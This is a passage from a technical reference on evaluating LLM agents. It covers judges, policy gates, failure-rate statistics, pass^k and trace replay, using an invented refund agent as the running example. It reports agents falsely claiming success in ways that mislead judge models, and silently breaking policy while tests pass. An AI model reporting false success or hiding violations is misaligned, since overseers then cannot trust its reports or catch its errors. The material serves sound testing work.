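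A check of the final state looks for one $12 refund on order 4417 in the shop's payment records. It accepts any wording and any sequence of calls, but it doesn't show whether the agent followed the rules along the way. Advani cites work by Cao and colleagues, who found procedural violations in 27 to 78% of the runs that an earlier version of the benchmark had counted as successes. The check also covers only what the tester thought to include. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 1,030 traces from security-focused coding tasks and confirmed 170 silent failures, in which the unit tests passed despite a security problem.

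Properties are useful when the tester doesn't know the right answer, as with real customers. For example, the total refund must never exceed the price of the order, and every order number in a tool call must already appear in the context. The loop detectors described earlier also check properties. A stricter property catches more failures but may reject good runs. Requiring a refund to equal the price of at least one item would catch the 12-cent refund, but it would also reject a legitimate partial refund for a small chip in the mug.

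Comparing related inputs, which software engineers call metamorphic testing, doesn't require a known answer either. Two wordings of the same complaint should lead to the same refund, and a complaint about both mugs should lead to twice the refund for one. If the failure is intermittent, a single pair of runs can be misleading, because the agent may have refunded 12 cents on the second run by chance and not because of the wording. The tester therefore has to repeat each version.

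### Silent policy violations and gates

A harness can also check a property before an action takes place. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tests this on the airline tasks in τ²-bench. The airline's policy forbids certain changes to bookings, but the tools carry out any well-formed request. With GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, 78% of failures left the database in a wrong state without any tool returning an error.

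Reddy and colleagues added four gates. A gate is a short program that reads the proposed tool call and the current records, then allows the call or rejects it with a reason. It never uses a model, so the same call and records always produce the same decision. One gate checked each cancellation against the fare rules, the time of booking, the insurance and the flights already taken. The others checked baggage changes, blocked changes to the number of passengers, and stopped the agent from editing a record it had not read.

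The agent attempted each of the 50 tasks five times, with and without the gates.

| | Without gates | With gates |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one run succeeds | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| Chance that five runs in a row all succeed | 8.0% | 26.0% |

When Reddy and colleagues repeated the test with 15 new runs per task, single runs improved by almost the same amount. The newer GPT-5.2 also improved, from 61.2% to 71.6%, but they did not repeat that test.

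Most of the benefit came from the cancellation gate. In an audit against the benchmark's reference solutions, all 161 cancellations it rejected were wrong. The baggage gate rejected 42 calls, but 40 of them were correct. A tester who assumed that deterministic checks are accurate would have recorded those 40 calls as agent failures.

Gates also don't tell the agent how to finish the task. In one case, the agent kept proposing forbidden calls and failed all five runs. Gates didn't improve results in the benchmark's shop, where the tools already reject most forbidden actions. Reddy and colleagues tested the gates on the tasks they had used while developing them, so the gain on new tasks may be smaller.

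### How well models judge traces

Some requirements are hard to express in code, for example that a reply should be polite and shouldn't promise the money sooner than the bank can deliver it. To check these, testers often give the trace to a second language model and ask it for a judgement. This judge can also make mistakes, including intermittent ones.

Advani tested how well five judge models, with five kinds of prompt, could detect false claims of success. The best combination had an AUROC of 0.65, meaning that, given one false claim of success and one real success, the judge rated the false one as more suspicious about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Giving the judge the full task specification did not raise the score above 0.65. Confident closing messages misled the judges, and false claims of success usually end with such a message.

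A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.83 on tasks it had not seen, but it had the advantage of training on labelled runs from the same benchmark. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may do better.

The choice of judge can greatly affect the rate of false alarms. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), a judge that assessed only the outcome raised false alarms on 33% of good runs. A judge with 14 billion parameters that assessed each step raised none, but one with 8 billion parameters flagged every good run.

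A correct verdict also does not help if nothing acts on it. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. Human reviewers found 23 defects in 100 test conversations, while the system's automatic gate flagged none of the conversations. The judge may still have detected some of the problems. In a set of 220 conversations, it noted a suspected bug in 125, but the gate responded only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed assertions.

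The judge's form was also too narrow. It had categories for the customer's intent, the brand's tone of voice and personalisation, but none for the contents of the cart or the confirmation of an order, so 113 of the 114 notes about carts and confirmations ended up under tone of voice. The most difficult problems involved several messages. In one test, a customer who already had items in the cart mentioned a dairy allergy and asked to confirm the order anyway. Judging the agent's answer requires comparing it with those earlier items.

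### Correcting for the judge's errors

When failures are rare, most of a judge's flags can be false, as with the early warning for text loops. Suppose 1% of the refund agent's runs fail, and the judge flags 90% of the failed runs and 2% of the good ones. The table shows the expected results for 10,000 runs.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Good runs | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
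| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

The judge flags about 2.9% of runs, nearly three times the true failure rate, and 198 of the 288 flags (69%) are false. It can still save a lot of work, because a person who reads only the flagged runs will find 90 of the 100 failures.

To estimate the failure rate itself, the tester has to correct for both kinds of error. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends calibration, in which people and the judge assess the same set of runs. Let *a* be the share of failed runs that the judge flags, *b* the share of good runs that it flags, and *f* the share of all runs that it flags. The failure rate is then

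*p* = (*f* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*).

In the example, this gives (0.0288 − 0.02) / (0.9 − 0.02) = 0.01, or 1%, which is correct. But the result is very sensitive to *b*. If the judge really flags 2.5% of good runs and the tester still assumes 2%, the estimate rises to 1.6%. The formula also requires *a* and *b* to differ. Zhang and colleagues point out that it can't correct a gate that never flags anything.

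Calibrating the judge is difficult when failures are rare. If 1% of runs fail, a random sample of 100 will contain only about one failure. *ScopeBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents stay within the limits of their assignment, therefore sampled 50 runs that the judge had flagged and 50 that it hadn't. An expert reviewed all 100 traces and found real violations in 36 of the flagged runs and in none of the others. Weighting these results to match the proportions of flagged and unflagged runs in the whole set gave an estimate that the judge cleared 90.5% of acceptable runs.

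A tester would still learn little about the refund judge's misses from this method, because only ten of the 9,712 unflagged runs contain a failure. The tester could instead plant failures, for example by changing 1200 to 12 in copies of good traces, and count how many the judge flags. However, planted failures may be easier to spot than real ones.

People also disagree about what counts as a failure. In another part of *ScopeBench*, five people labelled 100 traces, and the judge flagged nine that the majority did not. In eight of these, one or two of the five people had also seen a violation. In such cases, a clearer rule would probably help more than a better judge.

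The tester has to repeat the calibration when the agent changes. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) explains that a judge's error rates can depend on the traces it reads, so the rates for one agent don't generally apply to another. A new version of the refund agent might end its messages more confidently and mislead the judge more often. The paper recommends having people audit a random sample in which each run's chance of selection is known.

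Asking the judge several times removes some random errors. If the errors in the refund example were independent, a majority vote of three verdicts would flag 97% of failed runs and 0.12% of good ones. The 10,000 runs would then produce about 109 flags, 12 of them false.

In practice, judges' errors are often not independent. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) applied five judging methods to 931 traces and collected cases in which at least four of the five were wrong. A majority vote would give the wrong verdict in all of these cases. Repeated verdicts show how consistent a judge is, but the tester still needs human labels to know whether it is right. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends that researchers report the judge's error rates, the size of the calibration set, and whether their confidence intervals include the variation between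 repeated verdicts.

### Human review and tests of the tests

People can notice failures that nobody wrote a check for. In Wu's study, someone reading the assistant's output discovered about 70% of the silent failures, even though the system had 4,286 unit tests and 827 other automatic checks. Wu counted only incidents that the tests had missed, so the 70% figure doesn't show how useful the tests were. The study also covers a single system, whose owner was both its operator and its main reviewer.

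Human review is too slow to find rare failures reliably. If ten of 10,000 refund runs contain a certain failure, a person who reads 50 of them at random has a 5% chance of seeing it.

Wu also tests the checks themselves by deliberately causing the problem that each one should detect. One new check did not detect its problem, and the investigation showed that 67 existing checks had been running empty code for months and had therefore always passed. For the refund agent, a tester could add a second refund to a test copy of the payment records and see whether the final-state check detects it.

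### What developers test

Developers of open-source agents mostly test the conventional code around the model. *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) classified a sample of 759 tests from 39 frameworks and 439 applications. Tests of tools, parsers and similar components made up 30% of the framework tests and 39% of the application tests. About 5% of tests covered the part of the agent that plans with a language model, and about 1% covered prompts. DeepEval, a testing library that can use a model as judge, appeared in 1.1% of application tests and no framework tests.

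In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) looked at 157 popular agent projects in May 2026. Of these, 87.3% had conventional tests and 49.7% had some kind of evaluation, benchmark or adversarial test. This is compatible with the much lower shares that Hasan and colleagues found, because a project with a thousand unit tests and one evaluation counts fully towards the 49.7%, even though the evaluation is only about a thousandth of its tests.

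Both studies cover only public code, and companies may run other tests privately. Dai and colleagues found that tests of tool use over several steps were much less systematic than conventional tests. One likely obstacle is that developers usually view traces in programs that are separate from their test suites. Huo and colleagues note that developers may inspect a trace while debugging but rarely turn what they checked into an automatic test.

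## Measuring how often a failure occurs

Once an oracle can decide whether a single run passed, a tester can estimate the failure rate by repeating the task under fixed conditions and counting the failures. Any run the oracle misjudges is miscounted. The tester should also exclude invalid runs, as *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) does when a sandbox has died.

A developer learns very little from one run. If the refund agent pays the wrong amount in 2% of runs, a single test will miss the failure 98% of the time. Single runs also mislead people who compare agents. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), one configuration led another by 0.054 in a single run of a group of tasks, partly because it led by 0.300 on one task. Over three runs of each configuration, the lead shrank to 0.0035, with a confidence interval that included zero. In Bjarnason and colleagues' 60,000 coding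 traces, scores from single runs of the benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, so an improvement of two or three points could easily be due to chance.

### How many runs a rare failure takes to find

Suppose the refund agent fails in 2% of runs and the runs are independent. The chance that *n* runs all pass is 0.98ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, this must be at most 5%:

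0.98ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 ≈ 148.3.

The tester therefore needs 149 runs. The same calculation for other rates gives:

| Failure rate | Runs for a 95% chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A perfect record also leaves room for failures. At a failure rate of *p*, the chance of 100 passes in a row is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰, which equals 5% when

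*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.0295.

After 100 passes and no failures, a failure rate of about 3% is still plausible. After *n* passes and no failures, the highest plausible rate is roughly 3/*n*. If the failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* passes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to *e*^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. At *p* = 3/*n*, that is *e*⁻³, or about 5%.

If some runs fail, the tester can calculate a 95% confidence interval, using a method whose intervals contain the true rate in about 95% of repeated experiments. Let *f* be the observed failure rate. For 2 failures in 100 runs, the simplest formula, *f* ± 1.96√(*f*(1 − *f*)/*n*), gives −0.7% to 4.7%, but a failure rate can't be negative. The Wilson interval avoids this problem:

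[*f* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96. It gives 0.55% to 7.0%, so the highest plausible rate is more than ten times the lowest.

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework for testing agents, uses this interval to give one of three verdicts. An agent passes if the whole interval for its success rate lies above a required level and fails if the whole interval lies below it. Otherwise the result is inconclusive. If the required level is 85% and the agent succeeds in 90% of its runs, the verdict is inconclusive after 50 or 100 runs and a pass after 200. An ordinary test suite has no inconclusive verdict, so it reports a pass or a failure even when there are too few runs to tell.

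### pass@k and pass^k

Benchmarks that run each task several times often report one of two measures. pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all *k* succeed. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability *s*, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ and pass^k = *s*ᵏ.

The tester doesn't know *s*, and putting the observed success rate into these formulas gives biased estimates. To avoid the bias, the tester runs the task *n* times, counts *c* successes, and considers every possible group of *k* runs. There are C(*n*, *k*) groups, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. All the runs failed in C(*n* − *c*, *k*) of the groups and all succeeded in C(*c*, *k*), so the estimates are

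pass@k: 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^k: C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*).

Each group is a sample of *k* independent runs, so the average over all groups is an unbiased estimate. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) confirms this for pass@k by showing that the estimate's expected value is 1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ.

Suppose the refund agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs. Ten runs contain 120 groups of three. Only two runs failed, so every group contains a success, and the estimate of pass@3 is 1. All three runs succeeded in 56 groups, so the estimate of pass^3 is 56/120, or about 0.47. The biased method gives 0.992 and 0.512. Even with an estimate of 1 for pass@3, three attempts may not be enough. If the true success rate is 80%, all three runs fail in about 1 in 125 groups of three.

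The estimates become unreliable when *k* is close to *n*. *AgentWorld* (2026) also uses the example of 8 successes in 10 runs, estimates pass^8 at 2.2%, and treats this as the chance that eight users in a row will have a good experience. If the true success rate were 80%, that chance would be 0.8⁸, or about 17%. With ten runs, the estimate of pass^8 can only be 0% (seven or fewer successes), 2.2% (eight), 20% (nine) or 100% (ten). The estimate is correct on average over many experiments, but can be far off in any one of them.

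pass@k suits tasks where failed attempts do no harm and a dependable check can pick out a good one, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests. It also shows whether an agent can do a task at all. pass^k is better for work such as refunds, where every run affects a customer. A shop that handles thousands of complaints may find the failure rate *p* more useful than either, because the expected number of wrong refunds is *p* times the number of complaints.

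Both formulas need complete, independent runs. If an evaluator counts the unit tests of a single program instead, a program that fails some of them can still get a high or even perfect score. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) gives the examples of a program that passed 4 of 10 tests and got a pass@5 of 0.976, and one that passed 2 of 5 and got 1.

### What an average hides

An average success rate doesn't show whether failures are intermittent, like Maverick's on Q502. Pass@k and pass^k can help show this. In this invented example, two agents each succeed in half of their runs.

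| | Half the tasks always fail | Every task fails half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 50% | 50% |
| pass@3 | 50% | 87.5% |
| pass^3 | 50% | 12.5% |
| Tasks with mixed results in three runs | 0% | 75% |

Only the agent in the right-hand column fails intermittently.

Real models differ in the same way. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), which ran each task eight times, Kimi K3 succeeded in 29% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 28%. But Gemini solved 18% of the tasks in all eight runs (its pass^8), while Kimi's pass^8 was zero to two decimal places. Most of Gemini's successes therefore came from tasks it solved every time, while most of Kimi's came from tasks it solved only sometimes.

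Several other studies let us count tasks with mixed results. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) repeatedly tested a small coding agent on 128 tasks, and *AgentLens* (2026) ran a mid-range model, GLM-5.1, on 32 coding test cases. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) used 507 tasks from business software, and the table shows its results for GPT-5.2. Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, analysed 2,286 model-task pairs from Toolathlon, a benchmark on which 22 models attempted 108 tasks.

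| Study | Runs per task | Never succeeded | Always succeeded | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee | 3 | 65% | 12.5% | 22.5% |
| *AgentLens* | 5 | 3% | 47% | 50% |
| *Contain, Conform, Compare* | 8 | 65% | 8% | 27% |
| *One Success Isn't Reliability* | 20 | 15% | 9% | 76% |

The tasks and models differ too much for a direct comparison, but the number of runs clearly affects how often mixed results appear. A task that fails 10% of the time has a 27% chance of giving mixed results in three runs and an 88% chance in twenty. Lee's count of 515 mixed pairs is therefore probably too low.

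Lee also tried to explain why a model succeeds on one run and fails on the next. Lee counted a tool as canonical for a task if more than half of the successful runs by other model families used it. A run's adherence is the number of canonical tools it used, divided by the number of distinct tools that were canonical, used in the run, or both. Among the mixed pairs, successful runs had an adherence 0.060 higher on average than failed runs by the same model on the same task. After a call to a non-canonical tool, the chance that the next call was also non-canonical rose by 22.7 percentage points.

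Lee concludes that drifting away from the canonical tools causes failures. This rests on the assumption that the randomness that sets a run's course is unrelated to how likely the run was to succeed anyway. Comparing a model with itself on the same task removes differences in ability and difficulty, but Lee attributes all the remaining variation to token sampling, and servers and tools can also vary between runs. Lee acknowledges that an unobserved factor might affect both whether an agent keeps to the canonical tools and whether it succeeds. For example, a tool that times out could push an agent towards unusual tools and also make the task fail.

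The timing is another reason for doubt, because the difference in adherence wasn't statistically significant until three quarters of the way through a run. By then, an agent that was already failing might have started trying other tools. Lee estimates that restarting the least adherent third of runs at that point would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%, but didn't test this.

### Comparing two versions

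Suppose the shop's developers change the refund agent's prompt. The old version failed in 2 of 100 runs, and the new one fails in 6 of 100. Chance could easily explain this difference. If the versions are equally good, each of the eight failures is about equally likely to come from either one, so the chance that at least six come from the new version is about 37/256, or 14%. Fisher's exact test, the standard method for such small counts, also gives 14%, or 28% if the developers are testing for a change in either direction. Both figures are well above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

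To find out how many runs they need, the developers can use a standard formula that Bhardwaj also gives. For failure rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 90% chance of detecting the difference, each version needs about

*n* = (1.645 + 1.282)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

runs. This comes to 407 runs per version to tell 2% from 6%, and about 2,500 to tell 1% from 2%. With that many runs, even a trivial difference can become statistically significant. AgentAssay therefore reports a regression only if the difference also exceeds a minimum size that the tester has chosen.

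These calculations assume independent runs, but test suites usually run each task more than once. Suppose the 100 runs are ten runs on each of ten complaints, and all six failures occur on the same complaint. The developers have found a problem with one complaint in ten, and treating the runs as 100 separate complaints would greatly exaggerate how much they know about other complaints.

To compare the versions on complaints in general, they should treat each complaint as one unit. They subtract the old failure rate from the new one for each complaint, average these differences, and calculate the margin of error from how much the differences vary between complaints. *One Success Isn't Reliability* groups runs in a similar way for single models, by repeatedly drawing random samples of whole tasks with all 20 runs of each. This gives a margin of about 3.2 percentage points for GPT-5.2's average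 success rate of 46.3%. Treating the 10,140 runs as independent would have given a margin of only 1.0 points.

If testers care only about the tasks they ran, differences between tasks don't add uncertainty, and the usual formula for independent runs makes the margin of error too wide. In *Contain, Conform, Compare*, each session had 512 runs, four for each of 128 tasks. That formula gave a standard error of 1.75 percentage points, while using only the variation between runs of the same task gave 1.01.

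A small number of tasks makes pass^k especially unstable. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026) tested models three times on each of 119 Chinese chess positions. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a pass^3 of 5.9% on the full set, but zero on about half of the random subsets of ten positions.

### Stopping a test early

Testing can be expensive, so testers want to stop as soon as the result is clear. But it isn't valid to calculate an ordinary p-value after each run and stop when it falls below 5%, because each check adds another chance of a false alarm. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) treats this as a form of p-hacking.

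Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) allows the tester to check after every run. Suppose a failure rate of 10% is acceptable and 20% is not. The test then works as follows:

1. Choose the permitted risk *α* of rejecting an acceptable agent and the risk *β* of accepting an unacceptable one, for example 5% and 10%.
2. Start with a score of zero. After each pass, add ln(0.80/0.90), or −0.118. After each failure, add ln(0.20/0.10), or 0.693.
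3. Accept the agent if the score falls to ln(*β*/(1 − *α*)), or −2.25. Reject it if the score rises to ln((1 − *β*)/*α*), or 2.89.
4. If the score lies between these limits, run the agent again.

The score is the logarithm of a ratio: the probability of the observed results at a 20% failure rate divided by their probability at 10%. The test accepts the agent after 20 runs if none fail, and rejects it after five if all fail. If the true failure rate is 10% or 20%, the test needs about 54 runs on average, while a fixed-size test with the same error risks needs about 100. Bhardwaj's worked example for these settings gives averages of 52 and 34, but the formulas in the same paper give about 54 for both rates.

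The SPRT needs more runs when failures are rare. To distinguish a failure rate of 1% from one of 3% with the same error risks, it needs 111 passes to accept the agent if no run fails, and each failure adds about 54 to the number of passes needed.

Bhardwaj tested AgentAssay on shopping, customer support and programming tasks. The SPRT stopped after an average of 22 runs, 78% fewer than a fixed 100. However, every run passed, and an agent that never fails always reaches the acceptance limit after the same number of runs. The chosen limits therefore determined the reduction, and an agent that sometimes failed could need many more runs. The experiment also couldn't show whether the test would detect a rise in the failure rate.

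AgentAssay can also reduce each trace to a "behavioural fingerprint" of 14 numbers describing properties such as tool use, length and cost. Comparing fingerprints detected changes in behaviour 86% of the time, whereas comparing pass/fail results detected none. No run failed, so it is unclear whether the changes mattered to users. The full system saved 100% of the cost by reusing stored traces, but Bhardwaj notes that detecting a regression in a new version still requires new runs.

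The method assumes that runs are independent and that the failure rate stays constant during the test. Bhardwaj warns that a provider may break these assumptions by caching answers to repeated requests or by updating the model partway through.

A more flexible approach treats the test as a series of bets. Suppose a tester wants to show that the failure rate is above 1%. The tester starts with $1 and bets the whole balance on each run. A pass multiplies the balance by 0.97/0.99, and a failure triples it. If the failure rate is really 1% or less, these bets don't make money on average, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore check the balance at any time and conclude that the failure rate is above 1% if the balance has reached $20. Three failures in the first ten runs would be enough, because they would bring the balance to about $23.

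*Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* calls such balances e-values. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) extends the idea to audits in which the tester uses earlier results to choose the next cases.

### How retries distort a report

Many harnesses retry a failed task automatically. If the refund agent gets up to three attempts per task, and each attempt independently has a 20% chance of failing, all three fail in 0.2³, or 0.8%, of tasks. A report that counts only final results will show a success rate of 99.2%, although the average task takes 1.24 attempts.

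It is often wrong to assume that attempts are independent. If the agent always fails on 20% of complaints and never on the others, the failure rate is still 20% after three attempts. If it instead fails every time on 10% of complaints and in one attempt out of nine on the rest, the failure rate per attempt is again 20%, but about 10.1% of complaints remain unsolved after three attempts. Attempts can also depend on each other because a failed call stays in the context, because greedy decoding repeats the same output, or because the provider keeps sending a user to the same faulty server.

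Retries also help only with failures that the harness detects. Suppose 19% of attempts produce broken JSON and 1% produce a valid refund of the wrong amount. The harness retries the broken calls but accepts the wrong refunds. With up to three attempts per task, only 0.7% of tasks end in broken JSON, but 1.2% end in a wrong refund. The rate of wrong refunds is slightly higher than without retries because each retry is another chance to get the amount wrong.

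*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) adds that retries have consequences when an agent's calls change the outside world. In its tests of 19 models, scoring each model on its best of five attempts hid almost all the difference in ability between strong and weak models. It therefore considers pass^5 the more relevant measure for such agents.

### Whether more capable agents are more reliable

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general assistant tasks from the benchmark GAIA and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, with five runs per task. Accuracy rose steadily over that period, but reliability improved only slightly. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the results, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate on GAIA than their predecessors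 but no more reliable.

Reliability here is an average of several scores, including how well an agent predicts its own success and how well it copes with reworded instructions. The score closest to this reference's subject is outcome consistency. For a task with an observed success rate *ŝ*, it is

(2*ŝ* − 1)².

Five successes in five runs give an outcome consistency of 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, so a weak agent can score well. The Princeton team has corrected an earlier version of the formula that gave zero to every task with mixed results. The least accurate agent in the tracker succeeded 16.7% of the time but had an outcome consistency of 0.80, close to the 0.83 of the agent ranked first for reliability. The score measures how predictable an agent's results are, so a tester has to read it together with accuracy.

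Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero where they could and used only one harness per benchmark, so the results may differ for agents in everyday use. On τ-bench, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation of the rules they checked.

Newer models are still inconsistent on hard tasks. In *FinancialAuditBench*, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 69% of single runs but had a pass^8 of 44%. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66% and 31% on the same two measures, and GPT-6 Astra scored 44% and 13%.

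Rankings can also change with the measure. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on single-run success (58.3%) but second on pass^20 (46.9%), just behind Claude Opus 5. Kimi K3 solved 93.9% of tasks at least once in 20 runs, the highest share of any model, but its pass^20 was 17.6%. These pass^20 values are somewhat too high because the paper raises each observed success rate to the 20th power, which is a biased method. For example, GPT-5.2's reported pass^20 is 11.75%, but it solved only 8.7% of tasks in all 20 runs.

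*APIFlow-Bench* found much smaller gaps for the strongest models, which lost only 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points between pass^1 and pass^5. GPT-5.4 mini lost 26.3. The benchmark's 467 tasks require long sequences of dependent calls to software services, and a tester can't infer an agent's consistency on one kind of task from its results on another.

Longer tasks are harder, but that alone doesn't make failures more intermittent. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) ran ten open-weight models on 396 tasks, three times with each of two kinds of harness, for 23,392 runs in total. With the standard harness, the average success rate fell from 76.3% on tasks that take a person up to five minutes to 52.1% on those that take at least two hours. They define reliability in terms of pass^k, but their main results give only the success rate of single runs, which doesn't distinguish consistent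 failures from intermittent ones.

Some models' success rates fell faster with task length than they would have if every step carried the same independent risk of failure. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks. If a long task were like four short ones, the model would succeed on 0.758⁴, or 33%, of long tasks, but it succeeded on only 22.2%. The long tasks may simply contain harder steps, or more of them, than the calculation assumed. Khanal and colleagues instead attribute the difference to errors that lead to further errors. That explanation is more complicated and unlikely to be right, because a run with one fatal error has already failed, and when errors cluster in the same runs, more of the other runs have none.

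They also found that, for the four strongest models, results varied more on long tasks than on short ones. This follows almost entirely from the average success rates. A pass/fail result with success rate *s* has a variance of *s*(1 − *s*), which is largest at 50%. A model whose success rate falls from 94% on short tasks to 83% on long ones therefore varies more on the long tasks, while one that falls from 18% to 5% varies less.

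An agent's measured reliability also depends on how much the conditions vary. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) tested two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, on 20 office and shopping tasks in 1,280 runs. Rewording the instructions and adding distractions reduced Gemini's success rate from 96.9% to 88.1%. Gupta also made tools fail deliberately. A simple agent recovered from 38 of 47 such faults, and a more complex one that reflected on its mistakes recovered from 35 of 52.

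Gupta writes that single runs overestimate reliability by 20 to 40%, but the published comparison by type of task shows smaller gaps. The success rate in single runs was 0 to 12.5 percentage points higher than the rate of success in both of two runs. With only two runs per task in each setting, an agent that fails 10% of the time would pass both 81% of the time.

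## Finding the cause and classifying the failure

A failure rate shows how often the refund agent pays the wrong amount, but not why. To find the cause, a developer has to examine a failed run, which is possible only if the harness saved enough of it.

### What to record

The harness should save every model call and tool call as it happened.

| Record | What a developer can check after a 12-cent refund |
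|---|---|
| Final prompt, with every variable filled in | Whether some text in the context gave the price in dollars |
| Tool schemas sent with the prompt | Whether the words "in cents" reached the model |
| Sampling settings | Whether the temperature was what the developer intended |
| Model version and provider | Whether the model changed between two runs |
| Raw output, before parsing | Whether the model wrote 12 or the parser changed the number |
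| Tool calls, results and errors | Whether the payment system received the same number |
| Harness decisions | Whether the call was a retry after a rejected one |

Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, describe a recorder that saves most of this for cooperating agents. It also saves the order of the calls, because agents that work in parallel can produce the same calls in a different order. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) recommends saving both the settings the developer requested and those the provider received.

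Recording takes little time. In *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026), it took 23 microseconds and at most 1.44 kilobytes per call, although the test agents were tiny and real prompts can be much longer. Privacy is a harder problem, because a complete record includes customers' messages and sometimes passwords. Chronicle removes secrets before it saves anything, but this can hide the cause of a failure. If a quotation mark in a customer's name breaks the model's JSON, a saved prompt with a placeholder for the name won't reproduce the failure.

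### Replaying an output and sampling again

Replaying a model call tests the harness by passing the saved raw output through it again without calling the model. If a customer received 12 cents and the saved output contains 1200, the harness changed the number, and a replay will probably show where. If the saved output contains 12, the mistake was already in the model's text.

Chronicle can also replay part of a run and execute the rest with new code. In one of its six test incidents, the model used the order number as the refund amount, so order 4417 would get a refund of $44.17. A developer who adds an upper limit to the refund tool can replay the model's faulty call from the record, run the new tool on it, and check that the tool rejects the call. If the test also replayed the tool's recorded result, it would never run the new code, so it would fail whether or not the developer had fixed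 the tool.

In all six incidents, Chronicle's tests failed on the old code and passed on the repaired code. Chawla and Koul then made 192 small changes to the repaired tools. The tests detected 51 of them, including every change that let the harmful action through. Most of the undetected changes made no difference on the one saved input. The same people produced the incidents, repairs and tests, and they used fixed programs in place of the models, so it is unclear how many real faults such tests would catch.

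A replay doesn't show how often the model makes the mistake. For that, the developer has to resample, which means sending the frozen prompt to the model many times and counting the wrong outputs. Let *h* be the history before the step, and P(*F* | *h*) the chance of failure after that history. The failure rate of whole runs is the average over all histories:

P(*F*) = Σₕ P(*h*) P(*F* | *h*).

Resampling one frozen prompt estimates P(*F* | *h*), the failure rate for a single history, which may be far above or below the overall rate. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes another recorder, points out that hosted models change, so sending the same prompt a month later is a new experiment. Developers should therefore resample the unchanged prompt again whenever they test a variation of it.

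### Restarting a run from the middle

When a mistake develops over several steps, the developer may want to restart the agent partway through and let it continue. Luan and colleagues compared such restarts with complete reruns on 536 failed web tasks, using one model at temperature zero. Complete reruns reproduced the original failure 68% of the time, and restarts from just before the mistake reproduced it 81% of the time. In most cases the restart preserved only two or three earlier steps. When it preserved at least nine, its advantage grew to about 26 percentage points.

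Restarting requires the original state of files, databases and running programs, and a saved copy can look complete when it isn't. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) tested this in a simulated environment where tools sometimes failed at random and a fixed program replaced the model. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored each of 24 saved states five times with the same seed, and the five copies always matched one another. But when tool failures were frequent, the copies differed from the original run in 20 of the 24 states, because the saved states did not include the random number generator's position in its sequence. Saving that position too removed every difference. The final pass/fail result was the same throughout, so a tester who compared only results would have missed the problem.

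Some differences are harmless. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, re-executed the saved code of 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated collection of apps. Only 42 replays matched the original in printed text, database changes and final result. In 25 of the other 29, the first difference was the expiry time of a login token. When the comparison left out printed text, 66 replays matched. But a live agent reads the printed text and might react to it, so a developer can't always ignore such differences.

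A replay also needs a rule for tool calls that the original agent didn't make. A list of saved replies stops working as soon as the restarted agent makes such a call, as *Replayable Financial Agents* points out. Real tools can handle new calls, but they may respond differently than they did in the original run. In one of Luan and colleagues' replays, Wikipedia rejected a request that it had originally answered.

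### A diagnostic procedure

The following example combines these methods, using invented numbers. The shop tests its agent on the broken-mug complaint 206 times at temperature 1, and in four of those runs the agent gives the customer 12 cents.

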